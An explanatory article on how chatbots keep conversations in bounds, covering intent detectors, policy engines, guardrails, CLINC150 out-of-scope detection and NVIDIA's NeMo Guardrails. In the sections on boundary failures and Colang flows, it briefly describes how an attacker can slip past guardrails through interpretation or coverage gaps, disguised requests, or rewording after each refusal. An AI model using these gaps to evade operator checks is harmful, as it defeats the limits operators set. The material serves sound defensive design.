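# How chatbots decide whether a conversation is in bounds: intent detectors, policy engines and the gap between them

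## How a chatbot decides whether a conversation is in bounds

Companies usually limit what their public chatbots may discuss. Some limits keep the bot to its job, such as stopping a bank's assistant from planning holidays. Others are meant to prevent harm, such as the disclosure of a customer's data. Many systems enforce these limits with two components. A *detector* labels a message, or a whole conversation, by intent, topic or risk. A *policy engine* applies the operator's rules to that label and picks an *enforcement action*: answer, refuse, redirect the user, switch to another model, or flag the exchange for review.

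Designers began separating what a user wants from what the system should do about it long before today's chatbots, for reasons that had little to do with safety.

### The classical pipeline

GUS, a travel-planning program from 1977, introduced a design that dominated commercial dialogue systems for over thirty years and reached phones with Apple's Siri around 2010. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* that the program holds a *frame*, in effect a form, and uses the conversation to fill in its blanks, called *slots*, such as origin city, destination city and departure date.

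Given the request "Show me morning flights from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday", the language-understanding component first extracts a domain (air travel), an intent (show flights) and the values of four slots. A dialogue-state tracker then merges the new values with what the user said earlier, so a person who asked for a cheap restaurant and then adds "Thai food" gets a search for cheap Thai food. Next, the dialogue policy chooses the system's move, such as asking about an empty slot, confirming a value or querying the database. Language generation turns that move into a sentence.

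The dialogue policy also has to handle uncertainty, because speech recognisers make mistakes. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds on the recogniser's confidence. Below the lowest, the system rejects the utterance and tells the user it did not understand. Between the lowest and the second, it asks the user directly whether it understood correctly. Between the second and the highest, it includes the confirmation in its next question ("When do you want to travel to Shanghai?"). Above the highest, it continues without confirming.

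Developers often trained the understanding, tracking and generation components separately but trained the dialogue policy inside the assembled system, according to *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog System* (2020). The survey contrasts this with end-to-end systems, in which one model learns to produce a reply directly from the conversation and a database.

A frame-based bot hardly needed rules about forbidden topics, because it could do little beyond what it was allowed to do. It had forms only for flights and hotels, so it answered a request for a poem with "I'm sorry, I didn't understand that."

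### A language model with guardrails

That stopped being true once large language models, which learn to produce text from vast numbers of examples, began writing the answers. Such a model will attempt the poem, as well as legal advice and computer code. The operator now has to build the boundary that the frames used to supply, mostly with *guardrails*, which are checks outside the answering model that can stop or change what goes in or comes out.

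*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the ride-hailing company Uber in which an input guardrail first checks every message. If the message passes, it goes to the answering model, which can consult company data and use software tools. An output guardrail then checks the draft reply before the user sees any of it. The same mid-sized language model does both checks. It receives the message or draft with a written list of what this particular bot is for, and outputs one word, "allow" or "block". Because the user waits for both checks, Uber aims to finish nine in ten of them within a tenth of a second.

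Guardrails can also run in the background while the conversation continues. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes sometimes running slower checks this way, so that the user gets a quick answer and the company can still step in if a check finds something unsafe.

The vocabulary of policy engines comes from computer security. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a policy engine as the component that decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access to a resource. A policy enforcement point carries out the decision, and a policy information point supplies the facts. Programmers can use a ready-made engine, such as the open-source one described in Open Policy Agent's *Introduction*, which "decouples policy decision-making from policy enforcement". Other software sends it structured data and receives a decision.

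A chatbot's detector is loosely analogous to the information point in an access-control system. An access-control system can use facts that someone has already established, such as a user's name and group, whereas a detector's output is a guess about what a piece of language means, and any mistake in that guess carries over to the policy engine. A single component can also serve as both detector and policy engine. Uber's classifier does this by reading the message and the rules together and returning a verdict. Uber keeps the rules in a separate database that each bot's owners can edit.

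"Policy" has two easily confused meanings in this field. A *dialogue policy* is a procedure for choosing the bot's next step, which developers may write by hand or train by rewarding conversations that go well. In security, a *policy* is, in the words of Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, "a set of rules that governs the behavior of a software service." Either can lead to a refusal. The old dialogue policy rejected an utterance because the system could not interpret it, whereas a policy engine rejects a request because the detector has interpreted it, rightly or wrongly, as something a rule forbids.

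### Four requests to a train company's bot

Imagine a train company whose bot handles timetables, tickets and refunds. Four passengers write to it.

| Request | Detector's finding | Rule | Enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first train to York on Sunday | Timetable, high score | Answer travel questions | Pass to the answering model |
| A poem about autumn | Creative writing, harmless | Stay on the subject of trains | Redirect to what the bot offers |
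| Another passenger's booking | Booking, someone else's data | Never disclose | Refuse and flag for review |
| Which carriages have no staff at night | Passenger help or security risk, middling score for each | Clarify before answering | Ask what the passenger needs |

The timetable question is the easiest to handle, but its answer still goes through the output check. In Uber's design, that check also looks for replies that promise things the bot cannot do.

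The poem is an *out-of-scope request*: harmless, but outside the bot's job, so the company doesn't have to refuse it. Uber lets the owners of each bot choose whether to block such requests, answer them or steer the user back. A list of known attacks doesn't help a bot recognise out-of-scope requests. Pal and colleagues tested this on a collection of messages to four imaginary assistants. A guardrail with only a list of prohibited intents caught 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope messages. One with a general description of the bot caught 57.3% of the out-of-scope messages, and one with a list of permitted intents, revised once after the team looked at its errors, caught 93.5%. The comparison probably overstates that last version's advantage somewhat, because the team labelled the test messages using the same list of permitted intents that the guardrail reads. But the gap between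 14.5% and 93.5% is too wide for that to explain all of it.

In the third case, the topic alone doesn't determine whether the request is allowed. A passenger may see her own booking but nobody else's, so the policy engine needs the user's identity as well as the topic of the message. If the detector returns only "booking", the policy engine can't distinguish a request for her own booking from a request for someone else's. One way to supply information missing from the message is to attach facts about the user and the session to the request, as Uber's front end can.

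The last question might come from someone who wants to sit near a guard on a late train, or from a thief. Both would type the same words, so even a better detector couldn't tell them apart from that message alone. The decision is therefore left to the rules, and it depends on which mistake would be worse. The company could have the bot ask a question back, as the old systems did when they were unsure, or say where staff usually are but not where they are absent. Some systems hand doubtful requests to a less capable model, called a *fallback*.

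### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Most detectors return a score, and somebody has to set the *threshold*, the score at which the system acts. *Recall* is the share of unacceptable requests that the detector flags, and the *false-positive rate* is the share of acceptable requests that it flags.

Suppose the train bot receives 1,000 messages a day, and 50 of them break the rules. With the threshold at 0.8, the detector flags 40 of those 50 and 19 of the other 950. Recall is 40/50, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 19/950, or 2%. The company decides that ten misses a day is too many and lowers the threshold to 0.5. The detector now flags 47 of the 50 (94%) but also 95 of the 950 (10%), so about two thirds of the 142 messages it flags break no rules.

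Product settings can obscure the direction of this trade-off. According to the AWS manual page *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a "high" filter strength sets a low threshold, so the guardrail blocks content even when its confidence is low.

Uber's team reports recall of 95.3% and a false-positive rate of 3.6% for its best configuration, and 96.3% of that configuration's blocks were correct. But about half of the messages in this test deserved blocking. At the train company, where one in twenty does, the same two rates would give about 48 correct blocks a day and 34 wrong ones, so about 58% of blocks would be correct. An operator can learn little from either rate until she knows how common forbidden requests are among her own users. Uber also reports that, in live use on its own traffic, the system blocks fewer than 1% of acceptable messages and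 lets through fewer than 2% of unacceptable ones.

For some policies, a detector can avoid both blocking permitted text and passing forbidden text. For example, a program can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of words. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, when a language model can produce any finite text, a guard that makes neither error exists only if an algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. For some precisely written policies, no such algorithm exists, so no guard on such a model can enforce them without error. The proof doesn't show how often real guardrails go wrong, which has to be measured.

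### Why separate detection from policy

The usual reason is that rules change faster than models can be retrained. A traditional safety classifier learns from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. OpenAI points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer the rules from the labels, so changing the rules means labelling new examples and retraining. If the train company decides in December to let its bot discuss hotels, it would rather edit a line of text. *LPG* (2026), which proposes a fast guardrail with editable rules, observes that the constraints on real applications "evolve faster than any retraining cycle."

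Editing a written rule does not guarantee that the guardrail will follow it. *SingGuard* (2026) notes that a model given a new policy in its prompt may keep judging by the categories it learned in training. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models written policies and conversations and asked which rules each conversation had broken. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set of rules in 54.0% of cases when each rule stood alone. Its score fell to 35.3% when some rules carried exceptions or conditions that changed the effect of others, and to 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policies in an invented vocabulary. The scoring is strict, since one missing rule counts as failure, and a guardrail could block the right conversations while citing the wrong rule. Still, the results suggest that operators should test an edited rule before they rely on it.

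Separating intent detection from policy makes that testing easier. Uber records the policy version behind every decision and first runs a new policy on real messages in "shadow mode", where its decisions don't affect anyone. Amazon's guardrails have a similar "detect mode". Such records help an auditor check whether a passenger was wrongly refused because of a bad rule or a bad label, which need different fixes.

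Cost and speed matter too. When an AWS guardrail blocks an incoming message, the customer pays for the check but not for the answering model, which never runs. *LPG* found that guardrails that write out their reasoning took more than ten times as long as those that do not. Some systems therefore use a *cascade*, in which a fast detector checks every message and a slower one checks only those that look suspicious. But smaller and faster models can make more mistakes. The smallest model Uber tried approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate messages. The one it chose approved at least 99% of them but let through 15% of a general set of attacks, while a slower model, which took 150 milliseconds instead of 95, let through 7%.

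The alternative is to train the answering model itself to refuse, with no separate parts. OpenAI does this with its main reasoning models through a method it calls deliberative alignment, in which the models learn the safety policies directly and reason about them before answering. The advantage is that the model judges the full text it is responding to rather than a label. But a train company that rents a model from someone else cannot easily retrain it to refuse requests for poems, and an attacker who talks the model into answering has got past the only check. OpenAI uses both approaches, placing classifiers around models that have also learned to refuse.

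### Where the boundary fails

Once detector, policy engine and answering model are separate, things can go wrong between them even when each works as its designers intended.

A *coverage gap* exists when the answering model receives text that the detector never checked. Uber's guardrails do not check the intermediate steps in which the model uses its tools, and Pal and colleagues do not claim complete protection against attacks spread over several turns.

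An *interpretation gap* exists when the detector and the answering model read the same text differently. The detector may classify a message as an ordinary question about tickets, while the more capable answering model finds a forbidden request in it and complies.

*Label loss* occurs when the detector's label omits information that the policy engine needs for a good decision. Uber's guardrail gives one verdict per message. It blocked 92.2% of messages that mixed a legitimate request with an illegitimate one, so a passenger who asked for a ticket and a poem in the same message would probably get neither.

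The last failure is *feedback to the attacker*, where an attacker learns what the detector caught from a visible enforcement action. Uber's team assumes an adversary who can send unlimited messages and see every response, so he learns from each refusal which wording to change.

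## The CLINC150 test of out-of-scope detection

Detectors also fail without an attacker, most simply when a user asks for something the designers did not plan for. The intent classifier in a classical pipeline learns a fixed list of intents from examples. It scores each new message against every intent on the list and picks the one with the highest score. If a train company's classifier has intents only for timetables, tickets and refunds, it will label a request for a poem as one of those three.

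Most public datasets for testing intent classifiers could not be used to measure out-of-scope detection, because every message in them fitted one of the labels. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) built a dataset that also contains messages fitting none of the labels, and described it in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. Most researchers call it CLINC150, after Clinc, the company behind it, and the dataset's 150 intents.

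### What the dataset contains

Crowd workers wrote CLINC150's 23,700 queries in the short, informal style people use with a phone assistant. Of these, 22,500 belong to 150 intents across ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 queries for training, 20 for tuning and 30 for the final test. The other 1,200 queries are out of scope, and the standard version uses 100 for training, 100 for tuning and 1,000 for the test.

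Some out-of-scope queries came from workers who tried to write a request for one of the intents but produced something that matched none of them. Workers wrote others from prompts on topics that the team found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Both kinds resemble the in-scope queries. "Create a contact labeled mom" is out of scope, for example, although a request to text mom is in scope. Earlier experiments had often taken their out-of-scope queries from a different dataset, which made them easier to spot. The resemblance to in-scope queries also made the data harder to collect. Only about 69% of the queries that workers wrote for out-of-scope prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them.

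Larson and colleagues compared three ways of letting a classifier answer "none of these":

- **An extra class.** The classifier learns a 151st label from examples of out-of-scope queries.
- **A threshold.** The classifier learns only the 150 intents, and the system rejects a query if the top intent's probability is too low.
- **A separate classifier.** One model decides whether the query is in or out of scope, and another names the intent if it is in.

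They tried these on several systems, including BERT and two chatbot-building products, Google's Dialogflow and the open-source Rasa. BERT is a small language model from Google that developers fine-tune for tasks like this one. In the table, in-scope accuracy is the share of in-scope queries that got the right intent, and recall is the share of out-of-scope queries that the system identified as out of scope.

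| Method | System | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class, 100 examples | BERT | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | BERT | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Extra class, 250 examples | Rasa | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| Threshold | BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Threshold | Dialogflow | 90.8% | 26.7% |
| Separate classifier | BERT | 94.4% | 46.5% |

Rasa had the highest out-of-scope recall in the experiment, at 66%, so it still assigned about a third of the out-of-scope queries to a known intent. BERT almost never confused one known intent with another, but it missed about half of the out-of-scope queries. These results are for the 2019 versions and don't show how well either product performs today.

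More out-of-scope examples helped. With 100 of them, the extra class has as many examples as any single intent, although it has to cover everything else a person might ask. But adding thousands of Wikipedia sentences to the separate classifier's out-of-scope examples lowered BERT's recall from 46.5% to 40.4%. Encyclopedia sentences are unlike requests to an assistant, so they probably do little to help the classifier with the difficult cases.

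The threshold needs no out-of-scope training examples, but its results were erratic. Rasa's recall with a threshold was 31.2% on the full dataset and 1.0% when the team halved the training examples for each intent. This may be partly because the team picked the threshold that scored best on the tuning data. Only 100 of those 3,100 queries were out of scope, so a threshold that rejected almost nothing could still score well.

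### Why a confident score doesn't mean that a request belongs

The threshold method has a more basic weakness, which comes from the way classifiers compute their confidence. A classifier's raw scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. Most neural classifiers turn them into probabilities with a formula called *softmax*:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the raw score for intent i, n is the number of intents on the list, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. The results are all positive and add up to 1. Under the threshold rule in *DROID* (Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues, 2025), the system returns the intent with the largest p if that p is at least T. Otherwise it returns "out of scope".

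Suppose the train bot's classifier gives these invented raw scores to two messages.

| Message | Raw scores: timetable, tickets, refunds | exp of each | Sum | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first train to York on Sunday | 4, 1, 0 | 54.60, 2.72, 1.00 | 58.32 | 54.60 / 58.32 = 0.936 |
| A poem about Sunday mornings | 0, −3, −4 | 1.00, 0.05, 0.02 | 1.07 | 1.00 / 1.07 = 0.936 |

Every score in the second row is 4 lower than the one above it. Subtracting 4 from every score divides the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(4), so the probabilities stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The poem matches all three intents worse than the timetable question does, but it gets the same probability for "timetable" because its "timetable" score is higher than the other two by the same margins.

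The 0.936 therefore only indicates which of the three intents is most likely if the message belongs to one of them, and the poem does not. The threshold of 0.7 that Rashwan and colleagues settled on in their own experiments would let both messages through. Any threshold high enough to stop the poem would also stop the timetable question.

Rejecting messages with a low raw score instead may not solve the problem. Training on softmax probabilities doesn't constrain the overall level of the raw scores, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Beyond the Known* (2026) attributes the problem to training only on messages with known labels, which leaves the classifier overconfident when it is given a message that fits none of them.

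Still, out-of-scope messages often get lower probabilities, which is why BERT could catch 52.3% of them with a threshold alone. But an operator can't tell from a high probability whether a message is a timetable question or one of the poems the threshold missed.

### The fallback intent

Commercial products have the threshold rule built in. According to Google Cloud's *Intent matching*, a manual page for Dialogflow, Dialogflow gives each candidate intent a confidence between 0 and 1 and returns the best one if it reaches the threshold. If none does, the message goes to a *fallback intent*, which is only a label that triggers a stock reply, unlike the fallback models of newer systems. One example in Google Cloud's *Default intents* is "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?" Developers can also add negative examples, which are messages that should go to the fallback intent. This makes the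 product's approach close to the extra-class method.

That reply suits a passenger whose question the bot could have answered if it had understood her, but not one who wants a poem, because rephrasing won't help her. Both requests get the single label "fallback", so the policy that picks the reply can't give them different replies. This is a small, everyday case of label loss. Rasa's documentation describes a way around it. Rasa's fallback classifier works like Dialogflow's, but developers can also train labels for particular things the bot doesn't do, each with its own answer. The bot can then tell someone who asks for a job at the company that it recognises the request but can't handle it yet.

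Developers still have to choose the threshold. In the Rasa forum thread *FallbackClassifier threshold advice*, a user named Charles reports that with a threshold of 0.7 his bot rejected messages it should have accepted, because some of his intents scored only around 0.6. Someone replied that the choice of threshold is "still an open research question" and depends heavily on the data. The software company Cyara uses 0.3 in an example for a newer edition of Dialogflow. The two thresholds are not really comparable, because classifiers differ in how they spread probability across intents, and a list of 150 intents spreads it more thinly than a list of three.

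Despite these errors, bots of this kind seldom said anything outrageous, more because someone at the company had written their replies in advance than because of the detector. Larson and colleagues describe a personal-finance bot that mistakes an unsupported question for a supported one and gives an unrelated reply. That reply doesn't help the user, but it is still one the company wrote. Similarly, if the train bot files the request for a poem under "refunds", the passenger gets the refund policy, and the bot can't make up a more generous one.

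The protection covers only what the bot can say, so the bot can still choose the wrong action from those available to it. For example, one of CLINC150's intents is a transfer between a customer's bank accounts, and a bot that mistakes another request for a transfer may move money. A bot could also look up personal data by mistake. Those actions need their own checks, such as a confirmation question or an identity check.

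A chatbot loses most of this protection when a language model writes its replies, though some designers keep part of it by having recognised intents trigger written rules. Without that protection, a missed out-of-scope request gets a fluent answer to the question the user actually asked. This makes the 2019 classifiers' recall of 40% or 50% a much more serious problem for a bot that is supposed to discuss only trains.

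### What language models improved

Language models are also better detectors, at least on CLINC150. They need no training examples for the task, because the prompt can list the intents and tell the model to say when none of them fits. In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model prompted this way, with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They trained RoBERTa on the dataset's own examples, including 250 out-of-scope ones.

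| Detector | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Median time per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no training | 89.2% | 85.6% | 981 ms |
| RoBERTa, trained | 96.0% | 58.1% | 2.4 ms |

RoBERTa's results almost match BERT's 2019 results with the same number of out-of-scope examples, so the two experiments seem comparable and Claude's gain of 27 points looks real. But Claude takes longer and wrongly rejects more in-scope queries. Rodrigues and Vas also report F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, the share of rejections that were correct. These scores imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 158 of the 4,500 in-scope queries, or 3.5%, while RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 11. If 50 of the train bot's 1,000 daily messages were out of scope and these rates carried over, Claude would catch 43 of them and turn away about 33 passengers with in-scope questions, while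 RoBERTa would catch 29 and turn away two or three.

For out-of-scope queries, Larson and colleagues measured only recall, because wrongly rejecting a query only makes the user try again, while wrongly accepting one gives them a useless answer. That is reasonable for a bot that asks people to rephrase, but less so for one that refuses them or flags them for review.

The language model's clearest advantage appeared when the list of intents changed. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents into two halves, as if they belonged to two different apps, and trained RoBERTa on one. It scored zero on the other half because it had no labels for those intents. Any classifier with a fixed set of labels would do the same. Claude, which only needed the new list in its prompt, scored about 94% on both halves. Rodrigues and Vas tested only one language model and one trained classifier, and they care most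 about this case because they run a voice platform where every customer has a different list.

Small classifiers have improved too. DROID, built by Rashwan and colleagues, has an extra class for out-of-scope messages, but generates many of the training examples for it. It blends the internal representations of two messages with different intents and labels the result out of scope, so that the classifier learns to leave room between the intents. It also trains on general-knowledge questions from an unrelated dataset. On CLINC150, with a quarter, half or three quarters of the intents known and the rest held back, DROID's F1 score on unknown messages was between 92.5% and 98.6%, compared with between 59% and 64% for a plain softmax threshold. The size of that gap calls for some caution because the paper's results table gives the same figures for the plain threshold on a second dataset, so one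 of the two rows is presumably a copying mistake. The paper also says in one place that the team tuned DROID's threshold on known intents only, and in another that the tuning data included unrelated questions.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, tested a newer kind of product that falls between the two approaches. It takes a question with a list of options and, without training, returns a probability for each option. On a version of CLINC150 with unknown intents, one such product, Jev, scored 86.0, and an ordinary prompted language model scored 83.7. The method in *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025), which uses small trained classifiers for the known intents and language models for the unknown ones, scored 95.7. These scores are averages over 76 labels, so the label for unknown requests has little effect on them, and most of the difference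 probably comes from how well each system distinguishes the known intents. Jev also had the old problem of confident errors, which no threshold on its top probability would catch. In a separate test on CLINC150, it gave the correct intent a probability that rounded to zero for 1.8% of the messages that the researchers used to calibrate it.

### What remained difficult

Combining the two kinds of detector makes sense because they tend to fail on different messages. *Prompting for the Unknown* found that a large share of the out-of-scope errors made by language models and conventional classifiers did not overlap. The usual combination is a cascade that starts with the small classifier, but this again requires knowing when the classifier is sure.

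Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, score a new message by how badly the known examples, in combination, reproduce the classifier's internal representation of it, instead of using softmax. A message unlike anything in the training data should therefore get a high score even if one intent fits it better than the others. If the score is above a threshold, the message goes to Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model from Meta, with descriptions of the classifier's three best guesses. The model picks one of the three or answers that none fits.

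The team trained Llama to answer "out of scope" without using real out-of-scope messages. They took ordinary messages, gave the model only wrong intents to choose from, and marked "out of scope" as the correct reply. On 6,492 messages from users of a working dialogue system, with every message going to the language model, this training raised recall from 40% to 70%. Precision stayed at about 51%, so nearly half of the messages that the model labeled out of scope were in scope. These results are far from those on CLINC150, and they are probably a better guide to what an operator will see because they come from real users. The cascade can also miss out-of-scope messages at its first step, before they reach the language model. On data from a fitness retailer's chatbot, the share of out-of-scope messages that reached the language model ranged from 70% at the most economical threshold to 96%.

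Out-of-scope messages are even harder to detect in conversations among several people. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar, 2025) tested models on dialogue from television shows and on talk between visitors and a hospital's receptionist robot. With no examples, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 had F1 scores of only 12 and 6 on out-of-scope messages. BERT, with ten examples per intent, scored 49 and 41, but it was probably rejecting nearly everything, since it named the right intent for only 11% of the in-scope lines from television. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which is trained for step-by-step reasoning, scored about 35 on both. People scored 63 on the television dialogue, so some of the difficulty lies in the labels.

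In all these experiments the language model only labelled messages. Many operators skip that step and tell the answering model what its job is. The chatbot company BOTfriends says in *(Default) Fallback* that an instruction in the prompt is often enough today, whereas older bots needed a predefined reply to keep them from making things up. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *OffTopicEval*. They gave 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download, 21 narrow roles each, with written lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, and then asked them 3,351 exam questions unrelated to those roles.

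On average, the models failed to turn away 12% of the plain questions. When the researchers disguised the same questions as the bot's normal business, the figure rose to 71%. In English, the biggest Qwen 3 model refused 99% of the plain questions and 29% of the disguised ones, while Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% and 4%. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model refused 76% of the disguised questions, the best result among the main models, but it also turned away 27% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Reminding the models of their role within the prompt improved results by up to 41% for Llama 3.3.

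These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better. The disguised questions are also a harder test than CLINC150, which was designed to contain ordinary requests from people who don't know what a bot can do. Still, a 2019 bot that misread a question returned the wrong prepared paragraph, while each miss in this experiment was an answer the operator had told the model not to give.

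## NeMo Guardrails and rules triggered by recognised intents

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an open-source toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that is meant to give operators back some of the control they had when bots sent only prepared replies. The toolkit puts a dialogue manager, much like those in the classical pipeline, between the user and the language model. Developers write rules, called *rails*, in a small language named Colang. If the toolkit recognises an intent that has a rule, the rule determines what the bot does next; otherwise, the language model generates the next step.

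### One off-topic message, step by step

Suppose the train company builds its bot with this toolkit and wants it to turn down requests for poems and stories. The developer could write three definitions, following the format in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*:

```
define user ask for creative writing
  "Write me a poem"
  "Tell me a story about a dragon"
  "Can you make up a song?"

define bot offer train help
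  "I can't write that, but I can help with trains and tickets."

define flow creative writing
  user ask for creative writing
  bot offer train help
```

The first definition names an intent and gives examples of how people express it. NVIDIA calls the name a *canonical form*, a short standard description of what a message means. The second definition holds a fixed reply. The third is a *flow*, the rule that makes the bot offer help with trains whenever a user asks for creative writing.

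A passenger now writes "I'd love a few lines of verse about autumn", which shares hardly any words with the examples. NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* sets out what happens next:

1. The toolkit searches all the developer's example phrasings, for every intent, and picks the five closest in meaning to the message. It compares *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from text so that similar texts get similar numbers. "Write me a poem" would probably be among the five.
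2. The toolkit puts the five examples and their canonical forms into a prompt, together with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far. A language model continues the pattern and writes a canonical form for the new message, "ask for creative writing".
3. The toolkit finds the flow that starts with this canonical form and reads off the next step, "offer train help".
4. Because the developer has written a reply for that step, the bot sends it word for word.

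The first two steps are the detector, and the flow is the policy engine. The language model has only labelled the message, not written a poem.

Unlike a classical intent classifier, the model can generate any label. NVIDIA tells developers they can think of canonical forms as intents, except that "the bot is not constrained to use only the pre-defined list." A request that fits nothing on the list can therefore get an accurate new label instead of the closest existing one.

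But a new label has no flow, so the toolkit gives the language model the most similar flows, has it choose the next step, and then has it write the reply. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel bot that handles flight bookings by analogy with its flow for booking bus tickets. This is useful for legitimate requests, but it means the bot may also answer an off-topic request that nobody anticipated. In NVIDIA's tutorial, a bot whose only flow is for greetings receives a question about the capital of France. The model labels it "ask general question", the toolkit finds no matching flow, and the bot answers "Paris".

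When no flow applies, instructions in the prompt can still keep the bot on topic. In NVIDIA's *Topical Rails*, these instructions are enough to make a bot that answers questions about company policies decline to explain how to cook an apple pie.

### What each kind of rail checks

The creative-writing flow is a *dialog rail*, one of the five kinds that NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* lists.

| Rail | What it checks | What it can do |
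|---|---|---|
| Input | The user's message | Reject it or change it, for example by masking personal data |
| Dialog | The canonical form of the message | Choose a fixed reply, run an action or call the language model |
| Retrieval | Passages fetched from the operator's documents | Drop or change a passage |
| Execution | What goes into a software tool and what comes out | Control the use of the tool |
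| Output | The language model's draft reply | Reject it or change it |

Dialog rails are therefore prone to label loss. If a passenger asks for a refund and a limerick about the delay, the refund flow receives only "ask for refund". Input and output rails check the text itself, so they can catch some of what a wrong or incomplete label lets through.

Rebedea and colleagues tested one such pair of checks on 200 messages, half of them harmful. In the input check, a language model judges whether the message would lead a model to break its rules. In the output check, it judges whether the reply is legal, ethical and harmless. On its own, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 refused 24% of the harmful messages. With both checks, the system blocked 97% of them, along with 5% of the helpful ones. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained more thoroughly to refuse, the checks raised the share of harmful messages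 blocked from 93% to almost 99%, and the system blocked 2% of the helpful ones. The team advises developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

### The 2023 tests and the extra model calls

To test the dialog rails, the team turned two existing message collections into Colang applications, one of banking questions with 77 intents and one of small talk with 76. They tested 231 banking messages and 226 small-talk messages, with at most three per intent. The table shows the share of messages for which each model produced the right canonical form.

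| Model | Small talk, exact match | Banking, exact match | Banking, similar wording accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B | 87% | 76% | not reported |
| Falcon 7B | 81% | 70% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% | 38% | 73% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did so badly on exact matches partly because the wording of its labels varied. "Request a poem" correctly describes what the passenger wants, but no flow starts with those words. The team therefore accepted a label if its embedding was close enough to that of one of the developer's labels. This nearly doubled the model's score on banking questions, but developers had to choose another similarity threshold.

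Accuracy also depended on the number of example phrasings. With only three examples per intent to search, text-davinci-003's exact-match score on banking fell from 77% to 65%, and with one example it fell to 50%. With all the examples, the same model chose the right next step for 83% of banking messages, more than the 77% it labelled correctly, probably because it could still choose a sensible step when its label matched no flow.

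All these models are long out of date, and current ones would almost certainly label the messages better. But every test message belonged to one of the listed intents, and a newer model wouldn't change that. The scores therefore measure how often a bot recognises a request it has a rule for, not how it handles requests outside the list. CLINC150 had made it possible to test the latter four years earlier.

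The method is also slow. Labelling the message, choosing the next step and writing the reply can each take a call to the language model, and each call needs the result of the one before. Rebedea and colleagues put the total at about three times the time and cost of an ordinary reply. In the logs from NVIDIA's tutorial, the greeting, which has a flow and a fixed reply, took one call and 0.48 seconds, while the question about France took three calls and 1.79 seconds. So the train bot can quickly refuse a request for a poem, while a passenger who asks an unusual but legitimate question waits longest.

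Developers can reduce the delay by having the model predict all three steps in one call. They can also skip the model when labelling and use the canonical form of the closest example, which makes the label depend entirely on the similarity search.

### A fixed rule with an uncertain trigger

Colang flows are appealing because they are deterministic. Given the canonical form "ask for creative writing", the train bot offers help with trains every time, and an auditor can read the rule behind that response. But the canonical form is a statistical guess. If the detector recognises 82% of requests for creative writing, the flow will turn down only those 82%, even if it never fails. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that the toolkit's effectiveness is "closely tied to the performance of the KNN method", which searches for the closest examples (the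 "k nearest neighbours").

A wrong guess can trigger the wrong rule. Suppose a passenger asks "What's the story with the 9.15 to Leeds?" and the model labels this as a request for creative writing. The flow then runs as written, and the bot replies that it can't write stories. The bot will probably make the same mistake with the next passenger who uses the phrase, because the team sets the model to pick its most probable label instead of sampling one at random.

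A wrong or unexpected label can also leave the bot with no rule to apply. Someone asks for help with a wedding speech, the model labels it "ask for wedding speech", and no flow matches. The language model then decides what to do and may well write the speech. This is the more serious error, and the one an attacker would aim for, since he can bypass a flow by wording his request so that the detector never triggers it.

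NVIDIA now offers a more direct way to control topics, in which developers set the allowed topics and a dedicated 8-billion-parameter model checks each message. *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* explains how to set this up. *Guardrail Types* lists topic control under input rails, and describes input and output rails as the most common kinds. The model can still misjudge a message, but its output no longer has to match the wording of a flow.

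The toolkit also now reports more clearly why it stopped something. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, a check can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or change a text, and the newer of the toolkit's two engines distinguishes a block under the policy from a check that crashed. Without that distinction, an operator who counts blocked messages could mistake a software fault for a surge in forbidden requests.

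### IBM's Intent Guard and playbooks

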